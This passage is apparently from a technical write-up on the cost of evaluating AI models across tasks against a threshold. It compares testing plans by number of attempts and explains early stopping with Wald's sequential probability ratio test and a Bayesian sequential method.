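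If the evaluator knows neither order, one option is to rank the models first, which takes the most attempts when neighbours in the ranking are similar. Suppose that every pass in the table has a success rate of 65% and every fail 35%. Neighbouring models then differ on only one or two tasks, by 30 percentage points on each. For a 1% chance of a wrong ranking, the lower bound of Saad and colleagues is about 7,150 attempts if results have a noise variance of 1. Pass/fail results have a variance of at most 1/4, which reduces the bound to about 1,800. If the success rates were 90% and 10%, it would be about 250. A real method would need more attempts than these minimums.

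This table compares the plans, using 1,800 attempts as the minimum cost of ranking the models:

| Plan | What the evaluator assumes | Attempts | Attempts with a 60-pair audit | Saving with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | No order | 24,720 | not needed | none |
| Staircase walk | Both orders hold and are known | 3,193 | 9,373 | 2.6-fold |
| Binary search for each model | The tasks' order holds and is known | 6,180 | 12,360 | 2.0-fold |
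| Binary search for each task | The models' order holds and is known | 8,240 | 14,420 | 1.7-fold |
| Rank the models, then search for each task | The models' order holds | at least 10,000 | at least 16,200 | at most 1.5-fold |

### Stopping each test early

These plans all use 103 attempts for every tested pair, even if the model fails the first 20. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends stopping as soon as a result is clearly above or below the threshold, using a rule that accounts for the repeated checks.

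One such rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. In this example, it tells the evaluator to stop when successes outnumber failures by 8, or failures outnumber successes by 8. A model with a success rate of 35% then gets the wrong label with probability

1 / (1 + (0.65/0.35)⁸) = 0.7%,

which is within the 1% limit. The number of attempts depends on how clear the case is. The test takes 10 attempts on average at a success rate of 10% or 90%, 26 at 35% or 65%, and 64 at exactly 50%.

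If no pair lies inside the tolerance band, testing all 240 pairs this way takes at most about 6,300 attempts on average. That is 3.9 times fewer than with the 103 attempts per pair from Hoeffding's bound, without assuming any order. Part of the reduction comes from the bound being conservative, since about 55 attempts per pair would be enough.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the probability that a model's success rate on a task is above a threshold, which the evaluator can compare directly with 1/51. If all success rates are equally plausible at first, five failures in a row reduce the probability that the rate is above one half to 1/64, low enough to clear the pair. If the model succeeds once, clearing the pair takes seven failures.

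Kher and colleagues also use these probabilities to choose which task to run next. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. It hardly helped on a set of harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way almost every time.

Early stopping also reduces the advantage of the walk, which tests the pairs closest to the boundary. These are likely to be the slowest to settle. Suppose that the 31 pairs on the walk have success rates of 35% or 65%, and that nearly all the others have 10% or 90%. The average numbers of attempts are then:

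| Pairs tested | 103 attempts each | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Walk only (31) | 3,193 | about 800 |
| Walk and 60-pair audit (91) | 9,373 | about 1,400 |
| Walk and all inferred fails (170) | 17,510 | about 2,200 |
| Everything (240) | 24,720 | about 2,900 |

Testing everything with early stopping takes fewer attempts than the walk with 103 attempts per pair, and it would very probably find all three exceptions. If the evaluator runs the walk and then tests every inferred fail, the assumed order saves only about 700 of the 2,900 attempts. But the only inferred labels left are passes, so an exception among them would cause a false alarm rather than a missed capability.
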